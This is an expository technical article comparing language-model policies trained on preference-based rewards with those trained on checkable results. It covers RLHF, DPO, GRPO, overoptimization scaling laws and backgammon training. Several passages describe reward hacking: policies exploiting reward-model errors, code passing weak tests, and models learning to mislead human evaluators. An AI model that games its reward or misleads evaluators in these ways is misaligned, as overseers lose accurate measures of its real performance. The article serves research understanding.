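# Preference-Trained and Ground-Truth-Trained Policies Compared on Tasks with Checkable Answers

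## What is compared: training on preferences and training on a checkable result

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output, receives a reward (a number that rates the output), and adjusts so that highly rated outputs become more likely. Researchers call the program a policy because it is a rule for choosing outputs, such as the words of an answer, the lines of a function, or the next move in a game. In preference learning, the reward comes from judgements about which of two outputs is better, usually through a second model that imitates those judgements. On some tasks, the reward can come instead from a checker, which is a program or set of rules that decides whether the output is correct. Examples include an answer key for sums, unit tests for code, and the rules of chess for the result of a game.

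Preference learning exists mostly for tasks without a checker. No test can settle whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, so nobody can measure how far a policy trained on opinions about such letters falls short of what it might have been. On a task with a checker, researchers can measure the shortfall by training one policy on preferences (the preference-trained policy) and another on the checked result (the ground-truth-trained policy), then scoring both with the checker. What the difference in scores means depends on what else differed in how the two policies were trained.

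### Training on preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its present form. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on its predictions. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging new clips of the current policy.

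With language models the work usually goes in stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians. Developers start from a model that already imitates good answers. They sample two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. After many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score, r, so that preferred answers score higher. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

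P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that leads by 1 point is chosen 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points is chosen 95% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore identify only relative rewards, which is a real limitation on tasks with right answers. A reward model trained this way can rank two wrong solutions of an equation but has no score at which wrong becomes right. When both solutions are correct, a judge has to choose on some other ground, perhaps clarity or length, and the reward model learns that preference too. The formula also implies that judges rarely make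 mistakes when one option is much better than the other. People's error rate is steadier than that, so Christiano's team assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time.

The last stage is to optimize the policy against the fitted scores, with a penalty for straying:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy under training and π_ref the reference policy, usually the one from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over outputs that the trained policy produces. A larger coefficient β penalizes this movement more heavily. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how much a policy has been optimized.

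In theory, this objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy's probability for each output is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this solution to compute an output's reward from the ratio between the trained and reference policies' probabilities. It then puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices probable. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and, in its original offline form, no new outputs during training.

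### Training on a checked result

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the second procedure. The procedure keeps the objective above, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct output and zero otherwise. A verifiable reward is one computed by a checker instead of a learned model. The Tulu developers used about 15,000 math problems with known answers and a similar number of instructions whose constraints a program can test. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the checker extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with the key.

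The reinforcing step is easiest to see in GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the policy writes 16 solutions and the checker marks them. The algorithm subtracts the average mark from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the marks. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and a right answer earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training uses these values to raise the probability of the right solutions and lower that of the wrong ones. If all 16 fail, their marks are identical and the question provides no training signal.

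The exact solution given earlier shows how the two rewards differ even when both work well. A checker gives every correct solution to a problem the same reward, so the ideal optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps their proportions unchanged. A reward model also scores solutions on qualities other than correctness, so it shifts probability among the correct solutions towards those it scores higher.

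Training on a checkable result does not always produce a better policy than training on preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that it replaces noisy feedback with rare feedback, so a policy that almost never succeeds gets almost no signal. Judges can help in such cases by favouring partial progress. In the Atari driving game Enduro, random exploration seldom passes another car. The people in the 2017 experiments tended to prefer any progress towards passing one, and the policy trained on their choices beat the policy trained on the real score.

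### What is true, what people approve, what training uses

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that people often conflate. The oracle reward is what the developers want, such as a program that works. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time, who may overlook a subtle bug or trust a confident explanation. The training reward is the automatic substitute that the optimizer uses, typically a reward model fitted to human verdicts. It has the weaknesses of those verdicts as well as its own.

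On tasks with a checker, the checker measures the true reward, so training on the checked result makes the training reward equal the true reward. This holds only to the extent that the checker is accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes the remaining failure, in which output passes the check but is still wrong, such as code that exploits weak tests. The human reward, meaning evaluators' approval, needs separate measurement because it can rise without any gain in correctness, as Wen's group found.

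### Which learned rewards are preference learning

A learned reward is any reward that a trained model computes, and the literature is imprecise about what that model was trained on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, contrasts rule-based rewards with a reward model trained "on human preferences or labels". The phrase is harmless when choosing a tool, but it hides a large difference between preferences and labels that matters when measuring how much is lost by training on preferences. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows this difference by giving separate training formulas for the two.

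Reward models fitted to comparisons use the Bradley-Terry formula and learn only from which output won. Correctness predictors are classifiers trained on outputs labeled right or wrong, often from the answer key, and they estimate the chance that a new output is right. Judge models are language models that write a critique of an output or a verdict on it, from which the developer extracts a score. They may never have been trained on comparisons for the task at hand.

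Only the reward models fitted to comparisons are preference learning in the strict sense, but the other two are useful for comparison. A correctness predictor's labels do not reflect human preferences, so when a policy trained on it goes wrong, the problem comes from how the predictor was fitted or how the policy was optimized against it. A judge model shows how a policy performs when its evaluator cannot consult the answer key, as is often the case with human judges.

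Real systems mix the types. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, using an earlier DeepSeek model to judge which response in each pair was better. It trained its safety model on individual responses labeled safe or unsafe. The distinction between learned rewards and checkers is also unclear in some cases. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) classifies a model as a verifier if it decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Such a model can be very accurate, but it is still a learned reward and can make the same kinds of mistakes as other learned rewards.

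An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Either may be trained on correctness labels or on comparisons, so the name doesn't indicate whether preferences were used.

### Two measures of the difference

For example, a policy might solve 40% of a set of problems before training, 60% after training on the checked result, and 52% if trained on preferences instead. The gap is the true reward of the ground-truth-trained policy minus that of the preference-trained policy, here 8 percentage points. The share of gain recovered is the preference-trained policy's improvement divided by the ground-truth-trained policy's improvement, here 12 points over 20, or 60%.

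The gap and the share are both needed. If training with the checker had brought the policy only to 50%, and training on preferences to 42%, the gap would still be 8 points, but the share would be 20%. The share is negative when a preference-trained policy ends below its starting score. It is undefined when training with the checker gains nothing, as with the larger of two *Tulu 3* models, which scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after that training.

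### Where a gap can come from

One possible cause of an 8-point gap is error in the labels, where judges preferred the worse output. The 2017 experiments can isolate this cause because Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with human comparisons, with synthetic comparisons that always followed the true score, and with direct training on that score. The difference between the results with human and synthetic comparisons comes mainly from the judges, and it was small. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, though the human results rest on a single run per task. On one robot task, human labels did clearly better, apparently because judges had instructions to favour a robot that stood upright.

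A reward model trained on error-free labels can still be wrong, because it must generalize from a limited sample. With 700 synthetic comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched the results of training directly on the score. In the games Space Invaders and Breakout, training on synthetic comparisons never caught up with training on the score, and label error cannot explain the gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data may leave the policy short of the best one when no setting of the reward model's parameters can express the true reward.

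Optimization exploits fitting errors in the reward model. Suppose that on some problem the starting policy gives a right answer 40% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 59% of the time, and a wrong answer in an odd format 1% of the time. The reward model scores these 1, 0 and 3, overrating the odd format. With β at 1, the exact solution raises the share of right answers to 58%. Halving β lets the policy stray further, and right answers fall to 39%, while the odd format, originally 1% of outputs, rises to 53%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives the general version by writing the learned reward as a mixture of a true part and a spurious part, both of which optimization amplifies. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls.

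Exploitation of the reward model depends on whether that model is updated as the policy changes. When Christiano's team collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys.

The remaining causes are unrelated to preferences, and their effects can be as large as the one under study. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics in several ways, always using a checker to label the solutions. DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The model started at 47.4% on the Math500 test. GRPO raised its score to 58.1%, while offline DPO, which learns from solutions written before training began, raised it to 53.7%. Offline DPO therefore finished 4.4 points behind and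 recovered 59% of GRPO's gain, almost the same share as in the invented example above. This could be mistaken for a gap between preferences and ground truth, but the experiment used no human preferences or reward model. When DPO learned from fresh solutions throughout training, it reached 58.7%, level with GRPO given standard errors above one point. The stale solutions had caused the gap, with no measurable loss from the pairwise format.

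Results from a study that uses DPO to represent all preference learning may be specific to DPO, and theory gives further grounds for this caution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with training through a reward model on identical preferences. If the reward model is too simple to express the true reward but the policy can express the best behaviour, DPO does at least as well. If only the policy is limited, training through a reward model does at least as well. For finite data, the paper constructs a task whose true reward depends on a few features among many, and shows that learning the reward model takes far fewer comparisons than DPO.

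### What a clean comparison needs

Both policies must start from the same model. In *Tulu 3*, the smaller model scored 84.3% on GSM8K after DPO and 87.6% after training with the checker, but the checker training started from the DPO model. The 3.3-point difference therefore measures what a checker adds to preference training, not the gap defined above.

The two policies must also be trained on the same prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues report that their model's score on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0% after training with a reward model on ordinary chat requests, but rose to 58.7% after training with the checker on mathematics. The 23.7-point difference between the trained policies is nearly worthless as a measure of preference error, because only one of them was trained on mathematics.

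Both policies should be trained with the same optimizer, for the reasons that offline DPO illustrates, and with the same compute. *Tulu 3* reports about 4 hours on one machine node for DPO and 28 hours on two nodes for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used with both reward models and checkers. A study that compares these two runs gives PPO roughly fourteen times the machine time.

Lastly, the checker must not influence the preference-trained policy, and leaks are easy to miss. Many simulated environments end an episode when the robot falls over, which gives the policy information about the task that did not come from a judge. Christiano and colleagues removed those endings for this reason. Using the checker's score to choose which saved version of the policy to report is also a leak, because it discards the versions that overoptimization has made worse. Comparisons generated from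 the true score leak it deliberately, which makes them useful as a control for label error but a poor substitute for human judgments.

Few studies meet all these conditions, and many do not train two policies at all. A common shortcut is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from one fixed policy and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. This is done once with a learned reward as the scorer and once with the checker. Both runs use the same starting policy, prompts and number of samples, but neither trains the policy, so the result shows how well each scorer chooses among outputs the policy could already produce.

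## How true reward rises and falls as a learned reward is optimized

Raising n in best-of-n sampling selects harder for the learned reward, and plotting the true reward at each n shows when the extra selection stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Researchers had often seen overoptimization, but nobody had measured it carefully, because every point on the curve needs many human judgements.

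The three researchers avoided that expense by replacing the people with a model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, built for OpenAI's InstructGPT system, as the "gold" model and defined its score as the true reward. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized the policy against one small reward model at a time and scored its outputs with both that model and the gold model.

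These labels, like the synthetic comparisons in the 2017 experiments, contain no judging mistakes, so any difference between the two scores comes from fitting the small reward model or optimizing against it.

### How far best-of-n moves a policy

The horizontal axis of these curves is KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n it follows from n alone. Replace each output's learned score with its percentile among the starting policy's outputs, so that a single draw has a percentile u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities over the outputs that best-of-n returns gives the KL divergence:

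KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step follows because log u averages −1/n under best-of-n sampling. Keeping the best of 25 draws gives a KL divergence of 2.26, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives only 10.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is otherwise an upper bound, which is close when the policy rarely repeats an output. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original stays below log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. The divergence is also bounded when a checker selects the output and ties are broken at random. If 40% of a policy's solutions pass, the divergence is at most log(1/0.4),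 or 0.92, for any n, while the formula gives 2.26 at n = 25.

Gao and his co-authors plot their curves against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a reason for this choice. If rewards under the starting policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, a policy at a given KL divergence can raise the average reward by at most √(2σ²·KL), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. This bound is proportional to d.

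### The fitted curves

With R for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty in the previous section.) For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), and the gain returns to zero at d = α/β. For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.45 when d = 1.5 and returns to zero at d = 3.

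| Draws (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

True reward peaks at d = 1.5, a KL divergence of 2.25, which takes about 25 samples per answer. At d = 3, which takes 22,000 samples per answer, true reward has fallen back to its starting value. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so drawing 100 samples instead of 25 loses little true reward.

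The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With the same two coefficients, the peak would be at d = 7.4, a KL divergence of 55. The actual coefficients differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning does use far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Equal KL divergence therefore does not mean equal optimization across methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the learned score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. The reinforcement learning formula also fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

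The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the gold score well in that larger range.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. The amount of data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score, and larger models generally improved faster. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, but one pass over 8,000 gave a much better score.

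Two other changes had less effect than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

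### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the learned reward slows the rise in true reward but is not enough to make it fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both normal and with equal variance. An output that scores 2 points above average on the learned reward will then, on average, be 1 point above average on the true score. Half the apparent gain is noise, but selecting harder on the learned score still raises the true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the low starting slope of the gold score to this kind of error.

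They attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length. Selecting for a high score then yields answers far longer than any it trained on, for which extra length no longer makes an answer better. One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest, with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it ranked a sentence about a tornado picking up sharp debris highest, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

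Fresh comparisons on the current policy's outputs should delay the fall, as they did for the Pong agents trained in 2017. If the coefficients stay the same in each round and distances add across rounds, splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by βd log k. The loss from random noise remains. This is a calculation from the fitted formula, and the researchers did not test it.

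Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list three alternatives to a rise followed by a fall in true reward under best-of-n: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. Their theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward is too strong. Suppose the correct solutions to a problem lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the learned score and in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then returns a correct solution 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 1,000. Averages over many prompts are smoother, but a curve that has begun to fall on one problem may still recover.

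### The same shape without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They estimated the true reward by having GPT-4 compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

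Loosely constrained policies did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. These results therefore support the finding that true reward rises and then falls, but they don't establish which formula describes the curve.

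Offline DPO never scores new outputs during training, so it needs a different explanation from the one for reward models. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with one judge preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy treats those two answers alike. A policy that gives each of them half the time would do this, but so would one that always gives the third answer, which no judge has seen. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences absent from the data.

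### How much a larger set of comparisons can buy

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The starting policy chooses among the admissible responses without any knowledge of their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy chooses after seeing M comparisons, whose pairs someone fixed in advance, and may move at most a KL divergence of K from the starting policy. Its average gain then obeys

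gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first bound comes from the limit on movement. A standard inequality between averages under two distributions shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so every response outside the comparisons has an expected reward of μ. All of the gain must therefore come from compared responses that are admissible, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Setting N to the number of compared, admissible responses, plus 1 for the option of taking a response of average quality, gives the second term.

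For large budgets, a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling. Using the M comparisons on every pair among about √(2M) responses reveals their complete ranking, and choosing by that ranking achieves a gain of about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula don't change the ceiling or, for large budgets, the achievable gain.

The ceiling rises slowly with more data because of the logarithm under the square root. If every response suits every prompt (p = 1) and the KL limit does not bind, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4, about 1.4 times as much. The ratio is larger when comparisons carry over poorly from one prompt to another. With p = 0.01, the same increase in data raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.8, from a much lower start.

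In the formula, average true reward levels off as optimization increases. It never falls, because the proof uses the best reward estimate that the comparisons allow. The drop that Gao's team measured therefore requires a worse reward model, one that makes errors its own data could have corrected or is confident where it should have been uncertain.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The training prompts came from a public collection of chatbot conversations, about a third of them on coding and 8% on mathematics. A fixed 4-billion-parameter policy then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score on each curve.

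For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This is strong evidence against faster growth. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, since a line in log M explained 99.0%. The researchers' own test could not distinguish the two for this model, and log M fitted slightly better when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) was the better fit. The result also held when the researchers reweighted the responses by exp(β × learned score), an idealized form of reinforcement learning, instead of keeping only the best.

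These peaks are the most a developer could get. Finding them requires the gold score, and a developer who has only the learned reward must guess where to stop optimizing. Nobody has yet repeated the test with human comparisons or with a policy that is actually trained. The normal distribution is also an idealization, because the gold scores were skewed towards low values on four prompts that the researchers examined.

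Within this model, a checker that labels every sample removes the data term. The second half of the proof depends on responses for which the policy has no reward information, and none remain once the checker has scored every candidate. Only σ√(2K) is left, so the policy can keep improving as K increases. This holds only if every sample is labeled. Training a correctness predictor on the checker's results for a fixed set of outputs brings back a data limit, because the predictor has to extrapolate to outputs outside that set. A real checker also gives a pass or a fail instead of a normally distributed reward, so improvement stops once every answer passes.

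### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

The reward model affects how fast the true reward rises as well as how high it can go. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model's accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, does not alone determine how fast a policy improves. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. In the extreme case, as in the earlier GRPO example, 16 equally marked solutions provide no training signal.

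Reward variance, the spread of the scores over outputs that the current policy is likely to produce, limits how fast training can raise the average reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise it by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies this minimum time by ten. A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still have almost no variance if it gives nearly equal scores to the policy's usual outputs and its scores differ widely only on outputs that the policy almost never produces. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because it also multiplies the sampling noise in the training signal.

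In their main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each of the six, and on ArmoRM itself.

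True reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward than under less accurate ones, whose accuracy on the policy's own outputs was only 59% to 66%. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those outputs. The strongest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and accuracy (measured on both the policy's outputs and others). Six rewards are very few for a correlation, and the perfectly accurate one, which was deliberately compressed, helps make the −0.28 negative.

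For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward beat training on the true reward. All five reward models had more variance than ArmoRM, which made progress faster, and in a short run this outweighed their errors. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and in some cases fell. A comparison of the same two runs may therefore favour the learned reward after one pass and the true reward later.

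Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies. *EditScore* (2025), an image-editing study, found a small effect of the same kind. Its developers trained one reward model on GPT-5's labels and another on GPT-4.1's, which were less accurate but more spread out. The policy trained with the GPT-4.1 version scored higher than the other, by 6.38 to 6.29 when GPT-4.1 rated the results and by 5.83 to 5.77 when GPT-5 did.

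Best-of-n does not have this complication. It uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice. Results from best-of-n may therefore not carry over to training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a set of test comparisons for reward models. Accuracy on it strongly predicts how well a reward model does at best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning the outcome also depends on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on prompts like those in training predicted policy quality considerably better.

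### A true reward that is itself a learned model

The "true" rewards in these experiments all came from trained models, namely the 6-billion and 70-billion gold models, GPT-4 and ArmoRM. Such models make errors, and the gold model made one on the riddle about the sponge. The best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". This appears as an improvement on the gold curve, although an answer key would mark the answer wrong.

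Errors like this matter most when the gold model and the smaller reward model share them. If both models overrate the same bad answers, optimization produces more of those answers and the gold score keeps rising, so the curve turns down too late or not at all. Both of Gao's models came from the same GPT-3 family, and the researchers name correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. The gold score also leaves out any difference between people's recorded preferences and what they actually want.

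Answer keys and unit tests share no training data with the reward model, so tasks that have them provide a more independent test of these curves. Researchers have plotted best-of-n curves against answer keys, and the DeepSeek-R1 paper shows a training curve scored on programming problems. If the fitted formulas hold on such tasks, the share of correct answers should peak at a moderate amount of optimization. Larger reward models and more comparisons should raise that peak, with each further comparison adding less.

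## Games: learning from expert comparisons or from results

The rules of a game determine who won without a trained model, so games provide the independent test that a gold model cannot. They also provide a lot of human judgement, because experts have long recorded and criticized each other's moves. Researchers compared the two kinds of training on board games decades before anyone trained a chatbot on preferences. The one drawback of using winning as the true reward is that it depends on the opponent.

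### The same backgammon network trained both ways

In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their pieces in opposite directions around a track. The first to take all their own pieces off the board wins. A player can hit a lone opposing piece, sending it back to the start, and can block the opponent's path by grouping pieces together.

Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained small neural networks to score backgammon positions. On each turn, the program scored the position that each legal move would produce and played the move with the best score. The networks' inputs were 198 numbers giving the location of the pieces and the player to move, with no hints about strategy. Some networks learned from an expert's preferred moves, and others learned from the results of games.

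Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, had already worked out how to learn from an expert's preferred moves. The expert's move counts as better than each legal move the expert passed over. The network receives two of the resulting positions, a and b, and should output 1 if a is preferred and 0 if b is. It has two identical halves that each reduce one position to a single score, and the output depends only on the difference between the scores. This rules out circular preferences, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. With the usual S-shaped output function, the output is the Bradley-Terry formula. The network was therefore a reward model for board positions, almost thirty years before the experiments of Christiano's team.

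Tesauro chose comparisons because experts think about which of a few moves is best, and find it unnatural to give each move a number. An earlier program, trained on an expert's numerical scores, won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a backgammon program from Sun Microsystems. The program trained on comparisons won 64%, although its main network had about 300 weights instead of 8,000.

For training on results, the network played both sides of every game, starting from random weights. Its output, P, estimated White's chance of winning. Temporal difference learning moves each estimate towards the one that follows it:

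change in weights = α · (P(t+1) − P(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇P(k), summed over all moves k up to t

Here ∇P(k) is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at move k fastest, α sets the step size, and λ controls how much of the correction reaches earlier moves. With λ at 0.7, Tesauro's setting, the estimate three moves back receives 34% of the correction. If the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, training raises the 0.50 estimate and, to a lesser degree, the estimates before it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so all information about what counts as good play comes from the rules.

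The expert's data covered more than 15,000 positions in which the two sides could still hit or block each other. The largest self-play network, with 40 hidden units (intermediate units that let a network combine its inputs), trained on 200,000 games over two weeks. Tesauro then tested both kinds of network against the program Gammontool, playing 10,000 games with each network. Human beginners win about 40% of games against Gammontool, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%. The best expert-trained network won 59.4% and the best self-play network 66.2%. The self-play network also won 55% of 10,000 games against the expert-trained network.

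The gap against Gammontool is 6.8 percentage points, well beyond the error of about one point on each score. Random networks win about 1% of games, so the expert-trained network achieved 90% of the results-trained network's gain over random play. That share overstates how close the two networks are, because most of the improvement in both comes from no longer moving at random.

On 500 test positions, the expert-trained networks chose the expert's move more often than the self-play networks did, so ranking the networks by agreement with the expert would have put the weaker ones first.

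Training on results gave no advantage in the simpler parts of the game. When all the pieces have reached home and only need to come off the board, a computer can calculate the exact chance of winning after each move. Tesauro trained some networks for this stage on about 1,700 expert preferences and others through self-play. Small self-play networks chose the best move less often than the expert-trained ones, but larger ones caught up. Self-play networks also came close to the expert-trained networks in races across the whole board, though this comparison used agreement with the expert, a less reliable measure. The self-play networks did better only in the full game, where hitting and blocking make positions much harder to judge.

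### Why the expert-trained network lost

The expert-trained network played much like the expert, building blocks and settling into slow positional games. The self-play network ran its rear pieces early and did well in exchanges of hits, but it played the late racing stage rather poorly.

Tesauro suggests that the expert's style handicapped the network that copied it. Blocking play often leads to hard-to-evaluate positions in which both sides hold long walls of pieces. An expert knows how to continue from these positions, but a network that has learned to reach them by copying the expert may not. A self-play network trains on the positions its own moves produce. Offline DPO has a similar weakness in mathematics, where Lanchantin and colleagues removed the gap by training on fresh solutions.

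The backgammon experiment does not isolate this cause. Isolating it would require a third network, trained on the expert's comparisons of positions from that network's own games. The self-play network also trained on far more positions, roughly ten million, since it played 200,000 games of 50 to 60 moves each.

Another possible cause is that the expert was wrong. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes such a case. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls, such as 2-1, by "slotting", which means leaving a single piece on a valuable point and hoping that the opponent does not hit it. TD-Gammon, a stronger successor to the 1992 networks, rated slotting below "splitting" the two rear pieces, based on playing out both positions thousands of times with different dice rolls.

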